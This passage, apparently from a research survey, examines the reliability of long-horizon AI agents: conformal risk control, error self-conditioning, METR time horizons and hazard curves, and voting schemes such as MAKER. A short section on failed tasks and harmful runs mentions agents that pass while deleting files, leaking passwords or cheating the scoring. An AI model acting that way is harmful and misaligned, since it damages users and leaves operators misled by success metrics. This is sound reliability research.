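A deference threshold has the same problem as a cloned driver because it also influences which cases come next. Researchers who work on conformal methods call this feedback covariate shift. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) describes it as a loop in which past observations determine the agent's current policy (its rule for choosing actions), and that policy determines the distribution of the next observations. As a result, the observations are generally not exchangeable.

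*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) relies on the fact that a developer usually knows how a new version of an agent differs from the old one. Suppose the old agent deletes files in 10% of cases and half of those deletions are mistakes, so its risk is 5%, which is acceptable. A new version would delete files in 40% of cases. The developer can estimate the new version's risk without running it. Because the new version is four times as likely to delete files, each of the old agent's recorded deletions counts four times, which gives an estimate of 20%.

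The method caps how much more likely any action may become than under the old agent. It starts with low caps and raises them only as long as a conservatively adjusted risk estimate stays within the permitted limit. Simply picking the boldest version with an acceptable estimated risk would favour versions whose risk the data happen to understate. In use, the new version proposes actions and the software rejects some of them at random to enforce the cap. This keeps the expected loss below the chosen level with a finite calibration set, even though the agent's behaviour depends on that set. In experiments on designing biological molecules, a moderate risk limit also improved the results, because the system wasted fewer attempts on sequences that could not work.

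The guarantee requires that the old agent is safe enough, that both versions' action probabilities are known, and that the environment responds to a given action as it did before. The reweighting also assumes that situations come from the same distribution whichever version acts, and this assumption matters most for long runs. It is reasonable when a model answers separate medical questions, but not within a run, where step 41 depends on what the agent did at step 40.

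One could treat a whole run as a single action, but the probability ratios of the individual actions then multiply. If each of 100 actions becomes 10% more likely, the run becomes about 13,800 times as likely (1.1¹⁰⁰), and a single recorded failure would count that many times. Capping the ratio for the run at 2 would allow an average increase of only 0.7% per action over 100 actions. Large weights also make estimates unstable. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* argues that the average guarantee of Prinster and colleagues may not hold for the particular calibration set a developer has, because the variance may be high.

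A threshold calibrated under one policy is valid only for that policy. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), which deals with controllers of physical systems, adds a margin to the threshold so that it stays valid when the policy changes. The size of the margin depends on an assumption that there is a known limit on how much the change can raise a run's score from the same starting state. Such a limit is plausible when a small change in steering produces a small change in a vehicle's path. With a software agent, one different command can lead to an entirely different run, so a valid margin might be so wide that the agent would always have to ask.

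### Putting errors into a model's history

In the worst case in imitation learning, one mistake makes every later step wrong. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured what language models do after mistakes, using a task that requires no planning. The model receives a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn it gets a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

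They tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and all but the two smallest were almost perfect at the first turn. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. That requires an average hazard of at least 4.5% per turn, so first-turn accuracy was a poor predictor of accuracy on later turns.

The decline could come from the growing length of the text the model reads or from the errors in it. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Because they chose the errors themselves, any link between early and late mistakes can't be due to some runs being harder.

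When the history was entirely correct, smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect. When the history contained more wrong answers, accuracy fell further, including in these large models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. It may happen because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors most likely continues with more errors.

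Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning trained them to get tasks right rather than to continue a text, or because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the history, so they work out each turn from scratch. Prompting models to recheck earlier totals gave mixed results. Showing them only the most recent turns did help, which is possible here because the running total contains everything the model needs.

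These results come from 2025 models on an artificial task. Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed runs from three more realistic benchmarks and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. Unlike the tests with injected errors, these descriptions cannot establish that the earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

Self-conditioning begins only after the first error, so it does not raise the hazard or change how many runs contain an error. It increases the number of errors in runs that already have one, and probably makes those runs harder to rescue. Difficulty with long texts, however, can raise the hazard even in a run without errors.

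### The coupling between a step and a clean history

If errors attract more errors, the average error rate at a late step overstates the danger for a run that has gone well so far. Lin and colleagues give an exact expression for the difference. Call a run clean up to a certain point if no step has failed yet. Let p_k be the share of all runs in which step k succeeds, and q_k the same share among runs that are clean before step k, which is one minus the hazard. Let R_(k−1) be the probability that the first k − 1 steps are clean. The coupling ρ_k is the correlation between success at step k and a clean history. Then

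q_k − p_k = ρ_k × √(p_k(1 − p_k)) × √((1 − R_(k−1))/R_(k−1)).

This follows from writing the covariance between success at step k and a clean history in two ways, as R_(k−1) × (q_k − p_k) and as ρ_k times the two standard deviations. Equating them and dividing by R_(k−1) shows that q_k − p_k is proportional to √((1 − R_(k−1))/R_(k−1)), which grows as clean runs become rare. Suppose a step succeeds in 90% of all runs and the coupling ρ_k is 0.1. If half of the runs are still clean, the success rate among them is 93%. If only a tenth are clean, it is 99%. The average error rate is 10% in both cases, but the hazard is 7% in the first and 1% in the second.

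For a whole run of T steps, the true success rate R_T differs from the product of the average success rates by

R_T − p₁p₂…p_T = sum over k from 2 to T of (q₁…q_(k−1)) × (q_k − p_k) × (p_(k+1)…p_T).

Each term is the effect of replacing one average rate p_k in the product with the correct rate q_k. After all the replacements, the product is the true success rate. If the coupling is positive at every step, every term is positive, and multiplying the average rates makes the agent look less reliable than it is. Negative coupling makes the agent look more reliable than it is, as with the two steps that succeed on opposite results of a coin flip.

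Lin and colleagues measured the coupling between steps in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent does tasks such as finding an object and putting it somewhere. An agent based on the model Qwen3.5-9B did 512 runs of up to 50 steps in 134 games. A planning program calculated the distance to the goal after every step, and a step counted as successful if it did not increase that distance. Over the first 20 steps, the product of the average success rates was 49.0%, but 62.2% of runs had no failed steps. Over 50 steps, the figures were 13.9% and 27.4%.

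The strength of the coupling depends heavily on what counts as success. The next table shows this strength within repeated runs of the same game, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| A step succeeds if | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| it does not move away from the goal | 0.035 (0.002 to 0.067) | 0.021 (−0.006 to 0.047) |
| the action is possible in the situation | 0.178 (0.123 to 0.236) | 0.267 (0.202 to 0.329) |
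| it moves closer to the goal | 0.395 (0.304 to 0.478) | 0.265 (0.119 to 0.404) |

The evidence is weak for the first criterion. Llama's interval includes zero, and Qwen's barely excludes it. About 96% of Llama's steps met this criterion, which leaves few failures to correlate. These estimates compare only runs of the same game, which removes differences in difficulty between games. Without that restriction, Qwen's coupling rises from 0.035 to 0.079, so much of the larger figure may only reflect that some games are harder. An operator who wants to know the run failure rate has to count both the coupling between errors within a game and the differences in difficulty between games.

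In another experiment, models answered chains of four unrelated questions, either all mathematics or all trivia, in one conversation or in separate ones, with 150 chains for each of the four combinations. The correlation between errors was close to zero in three combinations and 0.089 (interval 0.023 to 0.159) for mathematics problems in a shared conversation. Lin and colleagues did not correct for running four tests, and they regard this result as a hypothesis about reused reasoning rather than an established effect. A strong correlation would have been surprising because the questions did not build on each other.

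Errors in stated confidence mattered far more in this experiment than dependence did. The models' confidence in single answers was off by an average of 16 to 20 percentage points, and the products of these confidences were off by 36 to 53 points for whole chains. In the one combination with a measurable correlation, overconfidence on single questions accounted for 46.8 points of the discrepancy and dependence for 4.8.

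### Where first errors enter and how often agents recover

In more realistic tasks, agents were much more likely to take a wrong step right after another wrong step. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, in which human annotators marked the first mistake. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. The comparison does not control for task difficulty, so it can't show how much of the increase the earlier mistake caused.

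These figures show roughly how much the effect can change an estimate made by multiplying per-step success rates. If each step depends only on the one before it, the average error rate in software engineering settles at about 4.8%. The runs had 28 steps on average, and if steps were independent at that rate, 25% of runs of that length would have no mistakes. But until the first mistake occurs, the probability of one is 3.0% at each step, so the share of runs without a mistake is 0.97²⁸, or 43%.

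Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs with a first mistake. The rate was 72% in software engineering and 19% in computer use. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A programming agent that overlooks its mistake can still learn from a failing test that something is wrong, and a passing test then confirms the repair. Computer-use agents noticed their mistakes more often but had less help fixing them. About 43% of failed runs had no single decisive mistake, so counting first mistakes misses these runs.

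Undoing a mistake may not save the run. In ALFWorld, Lin and colleagues found that after the first error, the remaining distance to the goal returned to its earlier value in about 60% of runs. Yet among runs with an error, only 10% of Qwen's and 8% of Llama's succeeded. They attribute this to the agents using too much of their 50-step limit to repair the damage. A step limit can therefore make an error absorbing even if it is reversible in principle.

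First errors often come early. In ALFWorld they came on average 35% of the way through the run for Qwen and 20% for Llama. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs of systems with several cooperating agents back to the earliest error that led to the failure. In the larger of their two collections, which had 88 runs, the median position of this error was 18% of the way through. In 72% of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. A language model annotated the runs. In 59% of runs, the error it chose was within one step of the decisive mistake that humans had marked. The study includes only failures, so it doesn't show how often agents recover.

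An early request for help could prevent much of the later trouble, but the agents gave little sign of needing it. At the step of the first error in ALFWorld, their average stated confidence was 86% and 84%. A rule to request help when confidence falls below 80% would probably have missed many of these errors.

Short tasks may not provide the right calibration examples for such errors. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs and found that planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting a constraint, came to dominate as tasks got longer.

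### Confidence that is too high late in a run

When coupling is positive, multiplying average success rates gives too pessimistic an estimate, but the agents' own forecasts became too optimistic as runs went on. Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step how likely the whole run was to succeed. In the first ten steps of ALFWorld, Qwen's forecasts were 12 percentage points too low on average. In the last ten, they were 42 points too high. Llama's were 30 points too high in the first ten steps and 83 points too high in the last ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecast error rose similarly on HotpotQA, where agents answer questions by searching for documents, but only 13 of its forecasts came from late steps.

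One likely reason is that the agent has not noticed its early errors. It continues from a false belief, and each new step looks sensible given that belief. In the runs studied by Rahman and colleagues, 84% of failures in software engineering and computer use ended on a step that was correct on its own. But the forecasts would drift upwards relative to the results even without unnoticed errors, because successful runs tend to finish early, leaving mostly failing runs at the late steps. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

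In ALFWorld, the step number alone predicted success better than the agent's own forecast did. Given a random moment from a successful Qwen run and another from a failed one, a simple model based on the step number scored the successful one higher 76% of the time, compared with 53% for Qwen's forecast. The figure for Llama's forecast was 29%, which is worse than guessing. On HotpotQA the comparison was less clear, and the agent's forecast ranked runs slightly better than the step number did.

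The forecasts for single steps were instead too low. Qwen's confidence in its individual ALFWorld actions was 23 points too low early in the run and 31 points too low at the end. An agent that asks for help when it has low confidence in its next action would therefore interrupt people too often, while one that relies on its forecast for the whole run would ask too rarely near the end.

Calibrating on all steps together can hide large errors at individual steps. On HotpotQA, forecasts from an agent based on Qwen2.5-32B were 17 points too pessimistic at the first step and 32 points too optimistic at the sixth. When Lin and colleagues fitted a single correction curve to the forecasts from all steps, the overall calibration error fell from 12.5 to 2.8 points, but the late errors barely changed because most forecasts came from early steps. A separate threshold for each step would keep the early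 steps from dominating, but only 15 of the 300 runs reached the sixth step. With 15 outcomes, a conformal threshold can't support an error level below 1/16, or about 6%.

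## Does the risk of failure stay constant? METR's task data

If an agent's hazard stays constant over a run, an operator can use its failure rate on short tasks to calculate its failure rate on long ones. Several researchers have tested this assumption on data from METR, a research nonprofit that runs AI agents on tasks of very different lengths.

### The length of task an agent completes half the time

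Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. Length is the time a human expert needs, which is usually several times longer than the agent takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs the agent six times on each task, scores the results automatically and fits a curve for the probability of success at each length. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the lengths at which this curve crosses 50% and 80%. These measurements don't guarantee performance, and they describe runs in which the agent cannot ask anyone for help.

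The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. In August 2025, GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes and its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in the forum post *tdko's Shortform*. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March 2026 the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the update uses longer tasks and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week.

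### A half-life for agents

In May 2025, Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the time a human would need for the task. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. If h is the half-life and t the length of the task,

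probability of success = (1/2)^(t/h).

This would happen if a long task were a chain of subtasks that all had to succeed, and each subtask's risk of failure were independent of the others and proportional to its length.

Setting the formula equal to p and taking logarithms gives the task length that an agent completes with probability p, t = h × ln(p)/ln(1/2). This length is 0.32 times the half-life for 80% success and 0.0145 times (about one seventieth) for 99%.

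Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough, given the noise, to the 0.32 that a constant risk of failure predicts. GPT-5 fits less well. Its 50% horizon is 137 minutes, so a constant risk would put its 99% horizon at two minutes and its 80% horizon at 44 minutes, but METR measured an 80% horizon of 25 minutes.

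Ord's hazard is a rate per minute of human work, but agents act in steps. METR notes that agents often take fewer actions than humans, for instance because they write a program in one go. A constant hazard per minute of human work therefore does not imply a constant hazard per step.

### A curve with falling hazards

Ord gave up the constant rate as the likely answer in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits a reanalysis that Gus Hamilton had published in January. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last, which adds one parameter k to the half-life model:

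probability of success = (1/2)^((t/h)^k).

If k is 1, this is the half-life model. The hazard falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model. Ord puts the typical value at about 0.6, compared with 0.37 for humans. At k = 0.6, the hazard ten hours into a task is 60% lower than after one hour.

The task length for a given success rate p is now h × (ln(p)/ln(1/2))^(1/k). For 99% success and k = 0.6, the factor is 0.0145^(1/0.6), or about 0.00086. An agent with GPT-5's 50% horizon would reach 99% only on tasks that take a human seven seconds, compared with two minutes if the risk of failure were constant. On tasks longer than the 50% horizon, the agent would succeed more often than under constant risk.

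| Task length, as a multiple of the 50% horizon | Success with a constant hazard | Success with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 99.3% | 95.7% |
| 1/10 | 93.3% | 84.0% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 35% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 20.3% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 6.3% |

The 99% horizon is very sensitive to k. Hamilton's estimates of k for the best models range from 0.6 to 0.9, and at 0.9 the horizon is 74 seconds instead of seven. The type of curve also matters. METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord points out that it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. He prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, and he regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain.

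### Easy and hard tasks

METR's data contain only one result per run, so they don't show how the hazard changes during a run. The curve compares short tasks with longer ones, so the average hazard can appear to fall even if it is constant within each task, as Ord noted in 2025.

Suppose that half of the tasks at every length are easy, with a 10% chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance.

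| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Apparent chance of failure in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 24% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 12.5% | 43% | 19% |
| 5 hours | 59% | 3% | 31% | 13% |
| 10 hours | 35% | 0.1% | 17% | 10% |

The last column shows the percentage by which the average success rate is lower than for tasks one hour shorter. It falls from 30% to 10%, although the agent never becomes less likely to fail as a run goes on, because at ten hours nearly all the successes are on easy tasks. If someone watched a run for nine hours and saw no failure, that would be strong evidence that the task was easy, and 10% would be a good forecast of the chance of failure in the next hour. But if the task was hard, the chance would still be 50%.

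An operator who can tell easy tasks from hard ones can also use the agent more efficiently. If the success rate must stay at 99%, the agent could do easy tasks of up to 5.7 minutes alone but would need help with hard tasks longer than 52 seconds.

Real tasks of similar length do differ a lot. METR found that, among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examined repeated runs of the same agent on the same task across 26 models. All the runs had the same result in 83% of cases. The figure would be about 60% if success depended only on the model and the length of the task.

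*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that we can infer little from the curve alone about how the hazard changes within a task. A log-logistic curve can come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. GPT-5 meets this condition, with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes and a 50% horizon of 137 minutes. With a suitable mix of difficulties, the same curve could even come from tasks in which the hazard rises. A Weibull fit with k = 0.6 for the whole collection shows only that k within a task is at least 0.6.

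### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs of the same task provide information that the curve lacks. If every task has a constant hazard, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. In the example above, both runs succeed on 81% of easy tasks and 25% of hard ones. The average is 53%, the same as the success rate for two-hour tasks in the table.

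If the hazard falls within a task, an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second than it was in the first. The chance that a single run succeeds on a two-hour task should then be higher than the chance that two runs on a one-hour task both succeed. The task length at which these two probabilities match is therefore more than two hours if the hazard falls, and less if it rises. In Zhao's model, the matching length is 2^(1/k) hours, where k now describes the hazard within a task.

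Zhao applied this test to METR's two public collections of runs. In the newer one, the median estimate of 1/k for 20 models was 0.66, which gives a matching length of about 1.6 hours and therefore points to rising hazards. No model's 95% interval lay entirely on the side of falling hazards in any of the main analyses. In the main analysis of the newer collection, the intervals for nine of the ten strongest models lay entirely on the side of rising hazards. But when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten intervals did.

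Faults shared by runs that METR launched together, such as a server problem, could also make their results agree, which would look like a rising hazard. Zhao therefore compared runs from different batches. The five strongest models in the older collection all still showed rising hazards, as did three of the five in the newer collection for which this comparison was possible.

The test relies on assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm. Runs of the same task must be independent once its difficulty is fixed, the mix of difficulties must be the same at every task length, and a two-hour task must behave like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. If longer tasks are harder for agents in ways that human time does not capture, the estimate of k can exceed 1 even if the hazard does not rise during a run. Telling these explanations apart would require running agents on the same task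 at several lengths, for example by stopping runs at intermediate goals.

Zhao's result is therefore stronger evidence against Ord's revised view than for rising hazards. It is also consistent with the positive coupling between steps that Lin and colleagues measured, because errors can cluster within runs whether the hazard rises or falls.

### Too few tasks for 99%

METR does not publish 99% horizons because they would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The current public collection has 228 tasks. Even if all of them were the right length, an agent with a 1% failure rate would fail only about two, and one task with a faulty scoring program would change the measured rate by 0.4 percentage points. Running each task more often helps little, since repeated runs of the same task usually have the same result.

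The data on long tasks are also limited. METR (2026) reported that 31 of the 228 tasks take a human eight hours or more, and that only five of these have measured rather than estimated human times. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks in the whole collection lack valid measurements.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. Their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more certain than any single horizon.

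Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI models, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with task length. Raising the 50% horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Neither the half-life model nor the Weibull curve can reproduce this range of nearly constant difficulty, which is another reason not to extend them to the very short tasks on which models would succeed 99% of the time.

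### Failed tasks and harmful runs

Even an accurate 99% horizon would not be a limit on harm, because METR's scoring programs judge whether the agent completed the task. An agent that gives up after an hour fails, and so does one that deletes the files it was supposed to repair. If an agent solves the task but sends a password to a stranger along the way, the run can still count as a success. METR's reviewers look for runs that passed by cheating, but the success rate still does not measure safety.

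The rate of harmful failures could therefore be far lower than the rate of failed tasks, or higher if many successful runs do damage. It may also depend on other factors, such as how many irreversible actions a task involves, rather than on how long the task takes a human. Because METR's agents work alone, the results do not show how many failures they would have avoided by asking for help, or how often they would have had to ask.

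## A million steps without an error: voting on every move

An agent needs an error rate of about one in ten million per step to have a 90% chance of finishing a million-step task without an error. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a model that gets roughly one step in a thousand wrong. They lowered the error rate by having the model answer every step several times and taking a vote. Their system, MAKER, solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error.

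The puzzle has three pegs, with all the disks stacked by size on the first. The player must move them all to the third peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. In earlier tests at Apple, reasoning models that wrote out the whole solution in one answer usually succeeded with up to five or six disks. Beyond that, their success rate fell to zero.

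### One agent for each move

MAKER makes a new call to the model for every move, and Meyerson and colleagues treat each call as a separate agent. The agent receives the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that does not involve that disk. The agent returns its move and the resulting position, which the software passes to the next agent. No agent sees the earlier reasoning, so neither a long history nor the mistakes in it can mislead the model.

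The software also discards answers that show signs of confusion and requests new ones, a step Meyerson and colleagues call red-flagging. It rejects answers that are longer than 750 tokens (words or pieces of words), are in the wrong format, or give a position that does not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once.

### Voting until one answer leads by k

For each move, MAKER collects votes until one answer has k more than any other. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others, and that, in the worst case, all wrong votes go to the same answer. The right answer's lead then rises or falls by one with each vote, and voting stops when the lead reaches k or −k. This is the gambler's ruin problem, in which a gambler bets one coin at a time until either she or her opponent has none left.

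Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The second probability is ((1 − p)/p)^k times the first, whatever w is. Since every sequence has exactly one such mirror image, the wrong answer's total chance of winning is also ((1 − p)/p)^k times the right answer's. The two chances add up to 1, so

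probability that the step is right = 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If this probability holds at every step, the success rate of a run is the probability raised to the power of the number of steps. The next table shows the results for p = 99% and a million steps.

| Required lead k | Error probability per step | Average wrong steps per run | Run success rate | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
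| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | almost 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 102 | almost 0% | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.03 | 36% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% | 4.08 |

### Why reliability gets only slowly more expensive

Each extra vote of lead makes an error about 99 times less likely in this example, so the task can be about 99 times as long with the same success rate. For a target success rate t over s steps, the required lead is approximately

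k = ln(s/ln(1/t)) / ln(p/(1 − p)), rounded up.

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a 90% success rate, a run of 1,000 steps needs a lead of 2 votes, a million steps need a lead of 4, and a billion need a lead of 5. The total number of votes for a run of s steps therefore grows in proportion to s × ln s, only slightly faster than the number of steps.

The voting formula assumes that errors are independent, so making errors a thousand times rarer takes only one or two more votes per step, whereas a conformal threshold would require a thousand times as much data.

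The number of votes needed also depends heavily on p. If the model is right only 60% of the time, a million-step run with a 90% success rate needs a lead of 40 and about 200 votes per step. At 50%, no lead is large enough to reach that success rate.

Small steps keep p high. They also make it likely that two right answers match exactly, which MAKER requires to count them as votes for the same candidate. If each agent made m moves in a row, two answers would have to match on all m moves. With p = 99% and the same lead, voting on 100 moves at a time would cost about 2.7 times as much per move, and voting on 1,000 at a time would cost about 23,000 times as much.

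### The million-step run

Meyerson and colleagues first estimated the error rates of several models on a random sample of moves. The rates barely changed as the number of disks increased. The reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest errors, but GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering, had the lowest projected cost among the proprietary models. Choosing it saved thousands of dollars. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have been cheaper still, but the service that hosted it was less reliable.

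The formula gave a lead of 3 for a success rate of at least 95%. With an error rate of exactly one in a thousand, the run would have a 35% chance of success with a lead of 2 and a 99.9% chance with a lead of 3.

The run used at least three answers per move, more than 3.1 million in total, and no human help. Three votes settled the vast majority of moves, and the number still undecided fell exponentially with each further vote. These votes are better evidence of the system's success rate than the single success, which is weak evidence on its own because a system that fails 95% of the time still has a 5% chance of succeeding on its first attempt.

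If errors had been independent and equally likely on every move, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. Meyerson and colleagues found many more such moves when they included long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Red-flagging, which discards those answers, reduced the number. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, but they were too rare to change the average error rate much. The main benefit of discarding them was that fewer errors fell on the same move.

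Move 10,241 needed 18 votes, far more than any other. The model receives each peg as a list of disks from bottom to top. In the wrong answers, it mistook the first disk on one list, disk 14, for the top one and put disk 13 on that peg, although disk 2 was on top. It wrote the 13 at the start of the list in some of these answers and at the end in others, so the wrong votes were split between two candidates, which presumably helped the right answer win. Both wrong positions contained all 20 disks and passed the format check. A program that checked that no disk lay on a smaller one would have rejected them.

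### Steps on which the model is usually wrong

The voting formula applies to each step separately, with that step's own accuracy in place of p, so a high average accuracy is not enough to make voting work on every step. Suppose a model is right 99.9% of the time on every move except one, where it is right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Requiring a lead of 3 votes lowers the accuracy on that move from 40% to 23%, and requiring a lead of 10 lowers it to 1.7%. A random sample of 10,000 moves from the 20-disk puzzle has about a 1% chance of including that move.

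If the wrong answers differ from each other, the right one can win with fewer than half the votes. It still has to be the most likely single answer at every step.

Anchan and Sen (2026) prove in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* that, as the number of votes grows, the failure rate of a simple majority vote approaches the share of cases in which the model is wrong more than half the time (plus half of any exact ties). For a 90% chance of finishing a million steps, that share would have to be about one in ten million or less.

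A small test can't establish that errors are independent across votes. Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini answer 10,000 sampled moves twice, and it got no move wrong both times. But if all votes were copies of a single answer on 5% of moves, and the model's error rate were 0.1%, the same test would still find no shared errors about 60% of the time. In the full puzzle, about 50 moves would then come out wrong no matter how many votes the system collected. The flawless run is strong evidence against that much dependence in this puzzle, but an operator with a new task would have only the sample.

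Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that voting fails on some moves in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. Two groups of n checkers have to swap sides on a row of 2n + 1 squares, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As in MAKER, the model received the strategy and made one move per call, and an answer needed a lead of 3 votes to win, but the software did not discard suspicious answers. The error rate was close to zero on most moves and above 50% on a few. In Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time on any move.

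| Model | Checkers per side | Moves | Success with voting | Success with voting and lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

GPT-5.2 with voting solved nearly all puzzles of 288 moves but no puzzles of 255 moves, so whether a puzzle contained a hard move mattered more than its length. Wang and colleagues also cite the million-step run as evidence that length alone does not explain reliability.

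The last column shows Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, lookahead. When the first votes on a move disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and the system votes again on the disputed move, using these predictions. This can help because a move may be hard only when the model starts from it. GPT-5.2 got the hardest of the 255 moves right half the time when it started there, but every time when it started two moves earlier. With 13 checkers per side, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per solution with lookahead, compared with 1.5 million for voting alone.

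On the hardest moves, the models mostly miscounted long rows of identical checkers, so they produced boards that were too short or too long. A check like MAKER's, which verifies that every piece is still there, would probably have caught many of these errors. Pushkin and Abbé leave open how well red-flagging handles systematic errors, and red-flagging could not catch a wrong move that leads to a plausible position.

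They also found that different models tend to make errors on largely different moves, which suggests that mixing models in the vote could help. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), different models reported hazard codes for chemicals, and voting among them corrected 36 of 37 failures by single models. But the failures were concentrated in a few of the seven substances, so the lack of overlap between the models' failures could easily be due to chance. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) warns that shared training data can lead many agents to the same wrong answer by similar reasoning.

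### Tasks less regular than Hanoi

Towers of Hanoi suits voting unusually well. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) finds that when models have the algorithm, their failures on this puzzle fit a pattern of small random errors adding up, and voting removes errors of this kind. The list of disks also contains everything the next agent needs, and each step has only one correct move.

The prompt gave the models a plan for solving the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could solve it, but they wanted to test whether models can carry out a known plan. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an account by Cognizant, whose lab led the work, names planning as the next step.

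In a first experiment in that direction, agents also had to decide how to split the task. Some proposed ways to divide a multiplication into two simpler problems, others voted on the proposals, and the system repeated this up to five levels deep. With enough votes, GPT-4.1 mini correctly multiplied every pair of five-digit numbers and about 95% of the pairs of six-digit numbers.

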